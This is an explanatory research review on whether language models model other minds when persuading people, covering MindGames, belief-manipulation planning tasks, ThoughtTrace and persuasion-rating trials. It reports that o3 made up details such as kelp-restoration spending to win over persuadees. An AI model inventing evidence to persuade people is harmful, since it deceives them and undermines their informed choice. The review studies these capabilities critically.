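The table shows the share of games won and the average numbers of questions and disclosures per game. In the last two columns, the figure for the hidden condition comes first.

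| Persuadee | Persuader | Hidden games won | Revealed games won | Questions asked | Facts disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% | 65% | 4.7 / 3.3 | 5.3 / 4.0 |
| Rational bot | People | 29% | 22% | 6.1 / 3.4 | 2.5 / 2.4 |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% | 0.4 / 2.2 | 4.4 / 3.7 |
| Person with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% | 1.6 / 1.4 | 1.9 / 1.7 |
| Person with own values | o3 | 43% | 94% | 0.6 / 1.1 | 5.1 / 4.9 |
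| Person with own values | People | 37% | 54% | 1.3 / 1.3 | 2.6 / 1.8 |

When persuading people, o3 was no longer at a disadvantage in hidden games, although it asked almost no questions. In both experiments, its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in revealed games but not in hidden ones.

Moore and colleagues then calculated what the rational bot would have chosen after each of these conversations. In hidden games with assigned values, o3 persuaded 51 percent of people but would have persuaded the bot 2 percent of the time. Human persuaders convinced 34 percent of people and would have convinced the bot 2 percent of the time. When persuadees had their own values, o3 won 66 percent of games across both conditions and would have won 12 percent against the bot. Human persuaders won 45 percent and would have won 4 percent against the bot.

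This calculation depends on GPT-4o correctly identifying which facts a persuader disclosed. In a check of 74 messages, it missed 8 of the 34 that contained a disclosure. A win requires disclosing two facts, so if GPT-4o missed individual facts at the same rate, the 2 percent should be corrected to 3 or 4 percent, still far below the actual success rates. Most of the persuadees who switched must therefore have done so for reasons that would not have made the bot switch.

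One such reason is that people treat ties differently. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its earlier choice, whereas a person might go along with the persuader since they lost nothing by doing so. Being persuadable also didn't hurt people with assigned values. In 19 percent of games, they chose a proposal that was better for them than the bot's choice would have been, and they almost never chose a worse one.

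### Did o3 persuade without modelling the other mind?

Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can succeed without planning theory of mind. Their argument depends on the claims that o3 showed no sign of this ability against the bot and that it still persuaded people.

The bot may have made o3 look worse at understanding others than it is. People often mention their preferences without being asked, and a persuader used to this may do badly with a partner who only answers direct questions. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that o3 was much better than people at choosing facts once it could see what the bot knew and liked. Choosing facts to suit the listener is a substantial part of modelling another mind, even if o3 was poor at getting the information itself.

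The bot's preferences were also unlike those of real people because they varied at random from game to game. In one game, the bot disliked student achievement, teacher satisfaction and economic competitiveness. Few real persuadees dislike such things, so a pitch that assumes they want healthy oceans and local jobs will usually suit them. A persuader who relies on this is still inferring what the persuadee thinks, but from what people generally want. In Bayesian terms, o3 may have relied on its prior and neglected to collect evidence. That would explain why it failed with the bot and did well with people acting on their own values, but it would explain less of its success when values were assigned.

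So the experiments support the narrower conclusion that o3 could persuade people without first asking what they thought. That may have been fairly easy, because the persuadees saw this instruction on their screen: "You should listen to the other player to help make your choice." The proposals were fictional, and the persuadees had no other source of information about them.

In the printed conversations, o3 also made up details. The game specifies only whether each attribute goes up, goes down or stays the same, but o3 told one persuadee that a proposal for ocean energy would spend 2 percent of its revenue on restoring kelp and coral, and told another that it would improve the health of marine ecosystems by 20 percent. Invented evidence can persuade people regardless of how well the persuader understands them.

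### How firm are the numbers?

Moore and colleagues had to discard much of their data. They collected 413 games with assigned values, of which 47 were unfinished. They excluded another 182 because the persuadee's choice before the conversation was not the best one under the assigned values. In the experiment with people's own values, they collected 422 games, of which 52 were unfinished, and excluded another 224 for the same kind of mismatch.

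The second set of exclusions raises doubts about whether the survey captured what people wanted. The survey answers correctly predicted the persuadee's initial choice in only 146 of the 370 finished games (39 percent), while guessing among the three proposals would be right 33 percent of the time. The survey answers that persuaders saw in the revealed condition were therefore a poor guide to what persuadees would choose, at least before the conversation.

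The 94 percent comes from the smallest group, in which only 18 of 83 finished games remained and o3 won 17. Even if the games were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74 to 99 percent. They were probably not independent, because one person could play up to five games.

Moore and colleagues repeated their analysis with the mismatched games included. In the experiment with people's own values, o3 still did significantly better than human persuaders in revealed games, and now did so in hidden games too. But the difference between o3's own hidden and revealed results was no longer significant, so the jump from 43 to 94 percent is not a reliable measure of how much o3 gains from seeing a person's values. Some persuadees in the mismatched games may also have chosen the persuader's proposal before the conversation, and their games would count as wins even though they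 hadn't changed their minds.

Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 succeeded by flooding people with information. Its messages were two and a half to three times as long as those of human persuaders. But when the researchers took account of message length and the number of different facts disclosed, disclosing more facts was not reliably associated with winning. With assigned values, longer messages were associated with losing. The effects of length are hard to separate from other differences between o3 and people when their messages differ so much, but this analysis does not support the idea that the amount of information was decisive.

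### Limits on planning as a rival explanation

Moore and colleagues also accept that o3 may have failed against the bot because it is bad at planning over several steps or at keeping track of what it doesn't know. If so, it might do just as badly at finding a fault in a machine, which also requires running the right tests before acting.

The earlier study partly supports this explanation. Moore and colleagues tested o1-preview on modified versions of the hidden game, with 20 games per version. Its success rate rose from about 20 percent to 60 percent when it first saw a complete example of a winning game. It rose to 80 percent, about the same as in the revealed condition, when a fixed format made the model choose explicitly between asking and disclosing. A hint to consider asking questions did not help.

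These results suggest that o1-preview could use the bot's answers to choose the right facts but seldom tried to get those answers. Moore and colleagues regard knowing what to ask as essential to theory of mind, because it shows that the persuader has a working model of the other person. But one example game is unlikely to have given o1-preview a new understanding of other minds. It may only have shown the model what kind of game it was playing. Models without the same training in reasoning also asked more questions in the altered versions, in some cases about everything the bot knew and liked, but they did not win more often.

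The published MindGames results include no model newer than o3, which several generations of models have since replaced. The 6 percent result for o3 is evidence that a model can answer questions about minds well and still fail to find out what a particular person thinks, but it isn't evidence that current models fail in this way.

### Changing beliefs without conversation

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested somewhat newer models on a task that requires planning but no persuasion. The model receives a list of goals about what characters should believe and has to achieve them by moving people and objects between rooms. In one example, Olivia must believe that a laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then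 move the laptop to reception while she can't see it.

Six models attempted 600 tasks, and 40 people attempted 15 each using a click-and-drag display. Slater and colleagues also turned every task into a set of questions about a finished story in which the same goals had been achieved. A model passed only if it answered all the questions for a task correctly. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed among the 440 that involved at least one false belief. The models' percentages are calculated from Slater and colleagues' counts.

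| | Bringing the beliefs about | Answering questions about them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| People | 54.8 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0 | 7.3 |

This is good evidence for the objection to observer tests. Four of the models had similar scores on the questions, but their success at producing beliefs ranged from 34 to 80 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the questions and worst of the four at acting. A model's answers could also be a poor guide to which tasks it would manage. GPT-5 failed the questions for 102 tasks but succeeded at 74 of them when it had to act.

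Tasks that involved only true beliefs were much less informative. Claude 3.5 Haiku did about as well as GPT-5 on these tasks, even though it failed every task that involved a false belief. Letting someone see the truth requires less planning than controlling what they see.

GPT-5's success does not show that it would have passed the hidden condition of MindGames. Slater and colleagues' characters go wherever the model sends them and form beliefs by fixed rules, such as noticing everything that happens in their room, so the model can work out what each character believes without asking, as a persuader can in the revealed condition. The characters also have no preferences to discover and no reason to resist. Comparisons with people need some caution too, because the people used a different interface and had to pass two practice tasks before taking part.

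### Persuading without understanding the argument

de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, reached a conclusion similar to that of Moore and colleagues by a different method. They collected 51 debates, of which 38 were between a person and a language model and 13 between two models. People picked their own topics, preferably ones on which they had strong opinions. In 28 of the debates with people, GPT-4 Turbo followed a set of rules for educational debate and wrote down what it took to be the other side's position and strategy before replying. In the other ten, people debated with ordinary ChatGPT.

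After the debate, 11 percent of those who had faced the model with the rules said they had changed their minds, which would be three out of 28. The reported figure for ordinary ChatGPT is 3 percent, which is impossible in a group of ten people, so the comparison is unreliable.

To test understanding, de Wynter and Yuan had five professional annotators and four language models answer questions about the arguments in the transcripts, such as whether the reasons given were relevant. The annotators agreed closely with each other, with an average kappa of 0.86, but the models' agreement with them ranged from 0 to 0.6. The models also named the second debater, which was always a language model, as the winner 62 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the annotators.

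De Wynter and Yuan conclude that language models can persuade people without understanding the debate. However, they used different models as judges and debaters to avoid models favouring their own text, so the models that failed to match the annotators were not the ones that had persuaded anyone. Someone could also be bad at grading arguments by a set of rules and still be good at working out what an opponent thinks.

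De Wynter and Yuan also turned the debates into audio and played them to 15 listeners in three groups of five. Listeners who didn't know that AI was involved said 62 percent of the time that their position had changed. The figure was about 34 percent for those who knew that at least one debater was an AI but not which, and 35 percent for those who knew which debaters were AIs.

The listeners also rated their agreement with each topic before and after the debate. These ratings changed only slightly in the first group and not at all in the other two, although listeners in those two groups said about a third of the time that their position had changed. Changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out if the ratings were averaged, or some listeners may have meant that they now saw the topic differently without agreeing with it more or less.

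## Comparing inferences with people's own reports of their thoughts

The listeners in de Wynter and Yuan's experiment didn't say whether a debate had changed their position until the debate was over. To find out what a persuadee was thinking at a particular moment, a researcher needs a self-report tied to that moment that the persuader can't see. Another person or a language model can then guess what the report contains, and the researcher can score the guess against it.

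### Collecting thoughts

Persuasion researchers have used thought listing, which asks people to write down their thoughts, since the 1960s. In 1968 the psychologist Anthony Greenwald argued that what people think in response to a message matters more for persuasion than what they remember of it, and Petty and Cacioppo's central route is based on the same idea. Dillard and Shen used thought listing to measure readers' reactance. The method suits a single message better than a conversation. If Tom listed his thoughts after talking to Ruth, he might write "she has a point," but Ruth would not know which point he meant.

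People can also think aloud as they go. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can reliably report information they are paying attention to at the time. They say talking does not change the thinking unless the instructions call for information the person would not otherwise have attended to, as a request for reasons often does. Thinking aloud works for someone solving a puzzle alone, but Tom can't do it while Ruth is listening.

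William Ickes and his colleagues use video to compare guesses about people's thoughts with those people's own reports. They record two people talking. Each person then watches the recording separately, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes it down. Each then watches it again, with the recording stopped wherever their partner reported something, and guesses what it was. Coders compare the guesses with the reports. Ickes calls the ability being measured empathic accuracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy*, he defines it only as the ability to infer the specific content of another person's thoughts and feelings, whatever process the guesser uses.

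### How accurately people guess

In an interview with Bye (2011), Ickes gave typical scores. Strangers meeting for the first time average about 20 percent and close friends about 30 percent. Married couples do about as well as close friends or slightly better. People who know only the general theme of a conversation and what someone like the speaker would probably think score about 5 percent. Ickes puts the practical upper limit at around 60 percent.

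Coders give partial credit, so a score of 20 percent does not mean that one guess in five is right. Hall and Schmid Mast (2007), in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, give three guesses about a student who had written "BORED!" The guess that the student was bored and uncomfortable earned the full two points, "calm, just listening; no emotion" earned one, and "kind of interested" earned none.

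That student was in something close to a persuasive conversation. Hall and Schmid Mast asked pairs of students to each list the five most influential films of the past ten years, then spend eight minutes trying to convince each other. Whoever got more of their own films onto the pair's final list won two dollars. Afterwards, 24 of the students watched the video and were asked to report only the thoughts and feelings they distinctly remembered having during the discussion. The researchers chose 16 of these moments, involving six students, and 197 other students guessed what each of the six had been thinking or feeling.

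The guessers scored 6.87 points out of 32 on average, or 21 percent, close to Ickes's figure for strangers. They had very little information, since the excerpts averaged only 28 seconds and some guessers had only the sound, only a transcript, or video without sound. Words contributed most to accuracy, followed by tone of voice and then visual cues. People who read the transcript did worse than those who could hear the conversation, but better than those who watched it without sound. A language model that reads transcripts therefore has the most useful single kind of evidence, but lacks tone of voice and visual cues.

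People's words still leave out much of what they are thinking. In Hodges and Kezer's (2021) *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, 326 White American students watched interviews with nine men who had grown up in the Middle East and tried to infer the men's thoughts. Their accuracy averaged only 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Coders also rated how closely each man's reported thoughts matched what he had been saying aloud, which Hodges and Kezer call transparency, and these ratings averaged 0.73 out of 3. When one man said that he didn't like to describe himself, he was thinking about a recent idea of his, "don't follow yourself", which nobody could have inferred from his words.

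Students whose guesses stayed close to a man's words were more accurate, especially when his words reflected his thoughts. People whose words don't reflect their thoughts aren't necessarily being dishonest. Hodges and Kezer point out that they may hold a thought back out of consideration or caution, or may have started thinking about something else, such as dinner.

Guessers also drew on stereotypes, and students who made more stereotypical guesses were slightly more accurate. Hodges and Kezer had expected the opposite; perhaps the stereotypes helped because they were less negative than the researchers had assumed. General beliefs can also make guesses less accurate. Ickes told Bye about research on abusive husbands, who tended to believe that women constantly have critical and rejecting thoughts about men. When these husbands watched a distressed woman talk about her marriage, they were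 much less accurate about her thoughts than other husbands. In Bayesian terms, a prior about people in general improves a guess only to the extent that it is true of the person in question.

Human accuracy also depends on effort and practice. According to Ickes, men matched women's scores once researchers paid them for accuracy, and feedback on one person's thoughts improved guesses about that person by about 10 percent within a session. So a test that compares a language model with unpaid students who have never met the speaker may underestimate how accurate people can be.

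### Private notes on conversations with AI

Jin and colleagues used written notes instead of video, which let them collect thoughts on a much larger scale. Their *ThoughtTrace* dataset has 10,174 thoughts from 1,058 people in 2,155 conversations with AI systems. Participants chose two everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, and spent up to ten minutes on each with one of 20 language models, without knowing which. They could attach a private reason to each message they sent and a reaction to each answer they received. Many messages have no note, as there are only about six notes for every ten messages.

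Three leading models from early 2026, since superseded, then tried to infer the notes from the conversation. Another language model scored each guess from 1 (contradicts the note or has no meaningful overlap with it) to 5 (has the same meaning). In a separate test, the three models predicted what the person would write next, with and without seeing the notes on the conversation so far. A model scored these predictions from 0 to 100.

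| Model | Inferring reasons (1–5) | Inferring reactions (1–5) | Next message, without notes (0–100) | Next message, with notes (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.83 | 2.36 | 21.4 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.02 | 2.87 | 22.1 | 28.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.94 | 2.40 | 21.3 | 35.5 |
| Average | 2.93 | 2.54 | 21.6 | 30.6 |

On the five-point scale, 2 means a vague connection and 3 means the guess captures part of the note but misses its core. The models did worse on reactions than on reasons, even though they could usually see the person's next message when guessing a reaction. A guess that the person was pleased would usually have been at least partly right, because 72 percent of the reactions expressed clear approval.

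The scores for reasons are also unimpressive because a program that copied out the person's own message might have scored about as well as the models did. Jin and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rate how much of each reason that message already conveyed, and the average was 3.22 on a similar, though not identical, scale. The models did add something for reactions. Their guesses averaged 2.54, while the next message alone averaged only 2.00 for how much of the reaction it conveyed.

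Two of the printed failures show how a follow-up message can mislead a model. One person asked for quick meals to eat before going to the gym, then wrote that they had no microwave and wanted other suggestions. GPT-5.4 inferred that they were partly dissatisfied, but they had written "Wow" in their note and praised the detail. Another person asked for a three-day workout plan, got one padded with nutrition advice, and then asked for a five-day diet. Gemini inferred that they were satisfied with the plan, but they had complained in their note that they never asked for the extra tips.

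An inference can get a low score and still be right. A student who had been getting advice on managing their time added that people at home kept interrupting them to ask for favours. Claude guessed that the student wanted help with the interruptions. The student wrote in their note that they felt close to a solution and had remembered another big problem that the plan should cover. Claude got 1 out of 5, although both explanations are probably true. People can have several reasons for sending a message, but each model had to give its guess in one sentence.

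Jin and colleagues tested no human guessers, so nobody knows whether people would have guessed better than the models. Ickes's percentages can't serve as a human baseline, because they come from different conversations and human coders scored the guesses by a different rule. The comparison between the three models is also uncertain, because their guesses didn't all have the same scorers. GPT-5.4 scored Gemini's and Claude's guesses, and Gemini and Claude scored GPT-5.4's.

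#### What the notes add

People often kept their complaints to themselves. In the same 1,985 conversations, Jin and colleagues found 1,000 usable cases of dissatisfaction in the notes and 450 in the messages. Users usually continued the task whether or not they were satisfied with the last answer, so continuing was poor evidence of satisfaction.

The true difference may be smaller than these counts suggest. People were asked in the reaction box where and why they were satisfied or dissatisfied, which invites them to look for faults, and nothing in the chat did the same. The count from messages also could not include dissatisfaction with the last answer in a conversation, because no reply followed it. In a typical conversation of eight messages, that is one of the model's four answers.

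Giving the models the notes raised their average score for predicting the next message from 21.6 to 30.6. One person asked what to do in Paris and received a five-day itinerary. Without the notes, the models predicted follow-ups such as travel dates or a question about the best time of year to visit. The person had written in the note that there was too much information, and when given this note, all three models correctly predicted a request for a shorter list.

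This gain applies only to notes that a language model had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for how informative they were. Participants could write notes at any time, so they may have written some after sending the message that the models were predicting. Even with the notes, the average prediction scored closer to "minimal overlap" (25) than to "partial match" (50).

Knowing what a person is thinking is not enough to predict whether they will express it or act on it. Someone learning the piano noted that an answer had too many bullet points but was realistic. All three models predicted the person's next message less well with this note than without it, and Gemini predicted a complaint about the formatting that the person never made.

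*ThoughtTrace* contains everyday requests for help, not attempts at persuasion. Its users brought their own goals and had little to lose by telling the AI system what they wanted. Someone being persuaded may want to hide a refusal or protect a relationship, which could make their private thoughts harder to infer. However, an observer of a persuasive conversation knows in advance that the most important question is whether the person is starting to agree.

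### Guesses by the conversation partner

In *RecomMind* (Kodama, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2024), one person recommends films to another, called the seeker. For each item that comes up, the seeker records how much they know about it and how interested they are in it, and the recommender records an estimate of both. The annotators of *RecToM* instead had to infer from the transcript whether a listener liked a suggestion.

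Recommendations succeeded more often when the recommender mentioned things the seeker did not know about but was interested in. The winning move in MindGames was similar. With both sets of labels, a researcher can see whether a recommender misjudged the seeker's knowledge or interest.

Kodama and colleagues also instructed a language model to reason about the seeker's state before replying. Human judges rated its replies as more consistent and its recommendations as more successful than those of a comparison system. But knowledge and interest are fairly easy to report, and a seeker who wants a good film has good reason to reveal them.

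Of these collections, only Hall and Schmid Mast's film discussions combine an attempt to persuade with people's own accounts of what they were thinking. Their 16 moments are enough to compare groups of guessers but far too few to train a model. The printed examples, such as "Stop going so fast" and "beaten", also give little indication of whether anyone had been convinced that a film was influential. A collection suited to persuasion would need the persuadee's thoughts about the proposal itself, recorded turn by turn and hidden from the persuader, and the persuader's guesses about them. *ToMATO* has hidden thoughts of this kind, but a language model wrote them.

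### What people can't report about themselves

Scoring a guess against a self-report treats the self-report as correct. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people are often wrong about what influenced them. They accepted that people know more than any observer about the focus of their attention and their emotions, evaluations and plans. But in their view, people lack direct access to the processes that produce these states, and offer whatever cause seems plausible when asked for one. If so, Tom would be a good source on whether he wants the Saturday shift, but a poor one on which of Ruth's arguments influenced his decision.

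Some of their evidence comes from a puzzle that Norman Maier set in 1931. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they thought of tying a weight to a cord and using it as a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint when he questioned them. Some participants had first seen a different hint, which Maier had shown to be useless, and all of them credited that one.

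In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a long application for a counselling job. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee during her interview. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the application guessed how such details would affect someone. The table shows how closely the women's reports matched the real effects, and how closely they matched the observers' guesses. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.

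| Rating | Women's reports and real effects | Women's reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The women correctly reported what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate. On the other three ratings, the women's reports bore little relation to the real effects but still resembled the observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups used the same common-sense theories about what influences people. The low correlations are imprecise because only five details varied, and group averages can't show whether some women knew what had influenced them.

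If Nisbett and Wilson are right, a language model can match people's stated reasons without identifying what caused their behaviour. It was trained on many explanations of why people do things, so it may produce the same plausible reason that the person gives. Nisbett and Wilson proposed the stricter standard of counting a report as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who knows the general situation. Applying this standard to *ThoughtTrace* would mean checking whether people's stated reasons predict their behaviour better than such an observer's guesses do.

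Their most important example for persuasion is a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman on busing, the policy of taking children to schools outside their area to achieve racial integration. High school students gave their opinions on 30 issues. A week or two later, groups of three who agreed about busing discussed it with a fourth student, who secretly worked for the researchers and argued persistently against the group's view. Opponents of busing became much more favourable to it, and most supporters turned against it.

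The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions, warning that the answers would be checked. Students who had not been in a discussion remembered accurately. Those who had been persuaded remembered opinions close to their new ones. On average, the former supporters recalled opposing busing, and recalled stronger opposition than the original opponents did. Nobody said that the discussion had changed their position.

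So "Did this conversation change your mind?" is a poor question even when the person answers honestly and in private. A forum user who was persuaded without noticing would not award a delta. De Wynter and Yuan's listeners may have made the opposite mistake, reporting changes that their ratings barely showed. Researchers avoid relying on people's memory by asking for a rating before and after the conversation.

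In the main reply to Nisbett and Wilson, Ericsson and Simon accept that people in these studies were no better than observers at naming what had influenced them, but they blame the questions. The participants had never paid attention to the information the researchers wanted, so they had to infer an answer instead of remembering one. Asking for specific thoughts soon after they occur is safer than asking a general question about causes. By this standard, "What went through your mind when she mentioned the car park?" is a better question for Tom than "Why did you hesitate?" The request for reasons in *ThoughtTrace* is closer to the second question.

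Later researchers have not settled the matter. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed. They had people choose between two photographs of faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and studied people's explanations for picking the face they had actually rejected. These explanations differed very little from explanations of real choices. If that holds for notes about conversations, rating how informative a note sounds, as Jin and colleagues did, does not show whether it is true. Motives matter as well as access to one's own thoughts. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, point out that people often try to suppress unwanted thoughts. Tom, for example, may not want to notice that he would rather stay in bed.

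Recording thoughts can also change them. Jin and colleagues warn that people who know they will have to describe their thoughts may adopt clearer or more extreme preferences, because these are easier to put into words. They therefore treat the participants' notes as reports of thoughts, which may differ from the thoughts as they occurred. Participants also knew that the researchers would judge the quality of their notes, which may have encouraged them to produce reasons they would not otherwise have had.

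The risk that reporting thoughts will change them is greater in persuasion, because a persuadee's thoughts are supposed to determine the outcome. If Tom has to write down why he is hesitating before he answers Ruth, he may think of two more objections and decide not to change his mind. He may also find that his objection looks weak once he has written it down. Either way, his notes could be accurate and still change the conversation. Researchers could measure this effect by having some persuadees hold the same conversation without taking notes and comparing what the two groups decide.

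## Measuring belief before, during and after a conversation

Giving a number is much less work for Tom than writing down his thoughts. A researcher could ask him to rate from 0 to 100 how much he agrees that he should take the Saturday shift, once before Ruth knocks and again after she leaves. He wouldn't have to remember his earlier opinion or explain what changed it. Most experiments on persuasion by language models measure success with ratings like these.

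### The persuasion delta

The persuasion delta is the rating after a conversation minus the rating before it, with the sign set so that movement toward the persuader's side is positive. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, define it as

delta = (rating after − rating before) × s

where s is 1 if the persuader argues for the proposition and −1 if the persuader argues against it. In their experiments, the persuader argues for the proposition when the first rating is 50 or lower, and against it otherwise. The people in this table are invented.

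| Person | Before | Persuader argues | After | Persuasion delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 40 | For the shift | 55 | (55 − 40) × 1 = +15 |
| A keener neighbour | 70 | Against it | 55 | (55 − 70) × −1 = +15 |
| A neighbour who dislikes pressure | 40 | For the shift | 30 | (30 − 40) × 1 = −10 |

Ratings also vary at random. Someone whose settled view is 50 might answer 43 now and 50 in ten minutes. Under Moore and colleagues' rule, a first answer of 43 means the persuader argues for the proposition, so the return to 50 counts as 7 points of persuasion. If the first answer is 57, the persuader argues against the proposition, and the return to 50 again counts as 7 points. This is regression to the mean, and here it tends to overstate the persuader's effect.

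The usual remedy is a control group whose members give the same ratings but have a conversation about something else. If people are assigned to the groups at random, the difference between the groups' average changes estimates the average effect of the persuasion. It doesn't show how much the persuasion changed any one person's belief. For example, Tom might have gained 5 of his 15 points even if he and Ruth had talked about the weather.

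### Two large trials

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI model condensed each description into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). People who rated their theory below 50 did not continue. The rest had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which either argued against the theory or discussed an unrelated topic.

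| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in belief after arguments against the theory | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Average fall in belief after an unrelated conversation | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Difference between the groups, in points out of 100 | 16.8 | 12.3 |

In Study 1, 27.4 percent of those who heard the arguments ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group. The result doesn't depend on the AI-written statements. For 303 participants, the theory they named closely resembled an item in a standard questionnaire, which they had also filled in before and after the conversation. Their ratings of that item fell 12 points more in the treatment group than in the control group.

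These figures come from the 2024 manuscript, and the public dataset was later found to contain errors. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers told *Science* they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding mistake had added stray rows. In September 2026 they released a corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the original abstract. The archive's summary still gives a fall in belief of about 20 percent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

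The second trial compared persuaders with each other and had no control conversation. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 people for 600 debates on issues such as school uniforms. They published the debates as the DebateGPT dataset. Each participant faced either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5, learned which side they had to argue, debated for ten minutes and rated their agreement again.

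Salvi and colleagues reversed the ratings of everyone who had argued for the proposition, so that higher always meant closer to the opponent. A participant who argued for uniforms and whose agreement fell from 4 to 3 would move from 2 to 3 on the reversed scale, one point toward the opponent. GPT-4 with personal facts raised the odds of higher agreement with the opponent by 81 percent compared with an ordinary human opponent (95 percent confidence interval 26 to 161). This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 percent of the time. Without personal facts, it did not differ significantly from a human opponent.

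The article originally reported that GPT-4 was also significantly more persuasive with the personal facts than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. The correct p-value is 0.07, so the trial doesn't establish that the facts made GPT-4 more persuasive.

The persuasive effect was also smaller than an 81 percent rise in the odds suggests. On average, GPT-4 with personal facts moved people 0.36 points further on the five-point scale than a human opponent did. In every other condition, participants tended to move away from their opponent and toward the side they had been told to argue, perhaps because arguing for it for ten minutes persuaded them. The change in opinion measured in this design combines the opponent's effect with the effect of the participant's own arguments, and part of GPT-4's advantage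 may be that it stopped people from persuading themselves further of their assigned side.

Both trials are good evidence that conversations with a language model can change the ratings people give, but neither tests whether the model could tell what people believed. Costello and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo each participant's first rating and written reasons before the conversation, information that Ruth would have to get from Tom.

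### What different studies count as persuasion

A rating of truth from 0 to 100 and a rating of agreement from 1 to 5 measure different things, and other studies use measures that differ more. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared language models with human persuaders. The studies yielded 12 comparisons and measured a varied set of outcomes, which the paper lists.

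| What the researchers measured | Comparisons | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude change | 4 | 5 points |
| Support for a policy | 3 | 5 points or 0–100 |
| How effective the message seemed | 2 | 5 points |
| Agreement with a claim | 1 | 5 points |
| Intention to do something | 1 | 5 points |
| Whether people complied with the persuader in a quiz | 1 | Yes or no |

Hölbling and colleagues put these on one scale by dividing each difference between model and human by the spread of individual scores. The pooled difference was 0.02 of that spread, indistinguishable from zero. But about 76 percent of the variation between the comparisons reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, and a single average does not show those differences.

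Some of that variation may come from differences in what the studies measured. A person can rate a message as effective because they think it would persuade others, without changing their own opinion. Hölbling and colleagues warn that such ratings may overestimate persuasion, and where a study offered several measures, they chose the one closest to real change. They tested whether the type of model, the format of the conversation and the subject explained the variation, but did not test the type of outcome. With only 12 comparisons, they would have had little chance of separating its effect from the others anyway.

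Even two 0–100 scales can measure different latent states. Costello and colleagues asked about belief, specifically how true a statement was. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026) similarly asks for a "level of confidence that this statement is true" from 0 to 100 percent. Moore and colleagues asked, "How much do you agree with the proposition shown?" For a proposition like "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role", the answer could reflect a belief about what would be best, an attitude to the job or an emerging intention to quit.

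### A rating after every message

Ratings taken only before and after a conversation can show that a person's belief changed, but not when. To find out when, Moore, who also led the MindGames experiments, and his colleagues used a system called PersuasionTrace. The persuadee answers the same question on a 0–100 scale before the conversation, after each message from the persuader and once more at the end, and these ratings form a belief trajectory. In the standard version, GPT-5 sends four short messages, so the persuadee gives six ratings within about ten minutes.

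Moore and colleagues analysed 255 conversations, each with a different person.

| Group | People | Conversation | Compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 9 | An unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats | |
| Standard | 32 | A proposition from DebateGPT | p < 0.001 |
| Personal | 106 | A decision in the participant's own life, over 2 to 10 turns | p < 0.001 |
| Audio | 24 | A DebateGPT proposition, discussed aloud | p = 0.002 |
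| Related beliefs | 84 | "Social media are making people stupid", with extra questions about connected beliefs | Not compared |

All three comparisons in the table depend on a control group of nine people, whose size is given in the appendix but not the main text. The published test statistics imply that these nine people's changes varied only about a third as much as those in the other groups, so one or two odd answers are less likely to have produced the result. A bigger worry is that the researchers recruited some groups at different times and filled them by quota, so the groups may have differed from the start. The researchers advise caution about comparing them.

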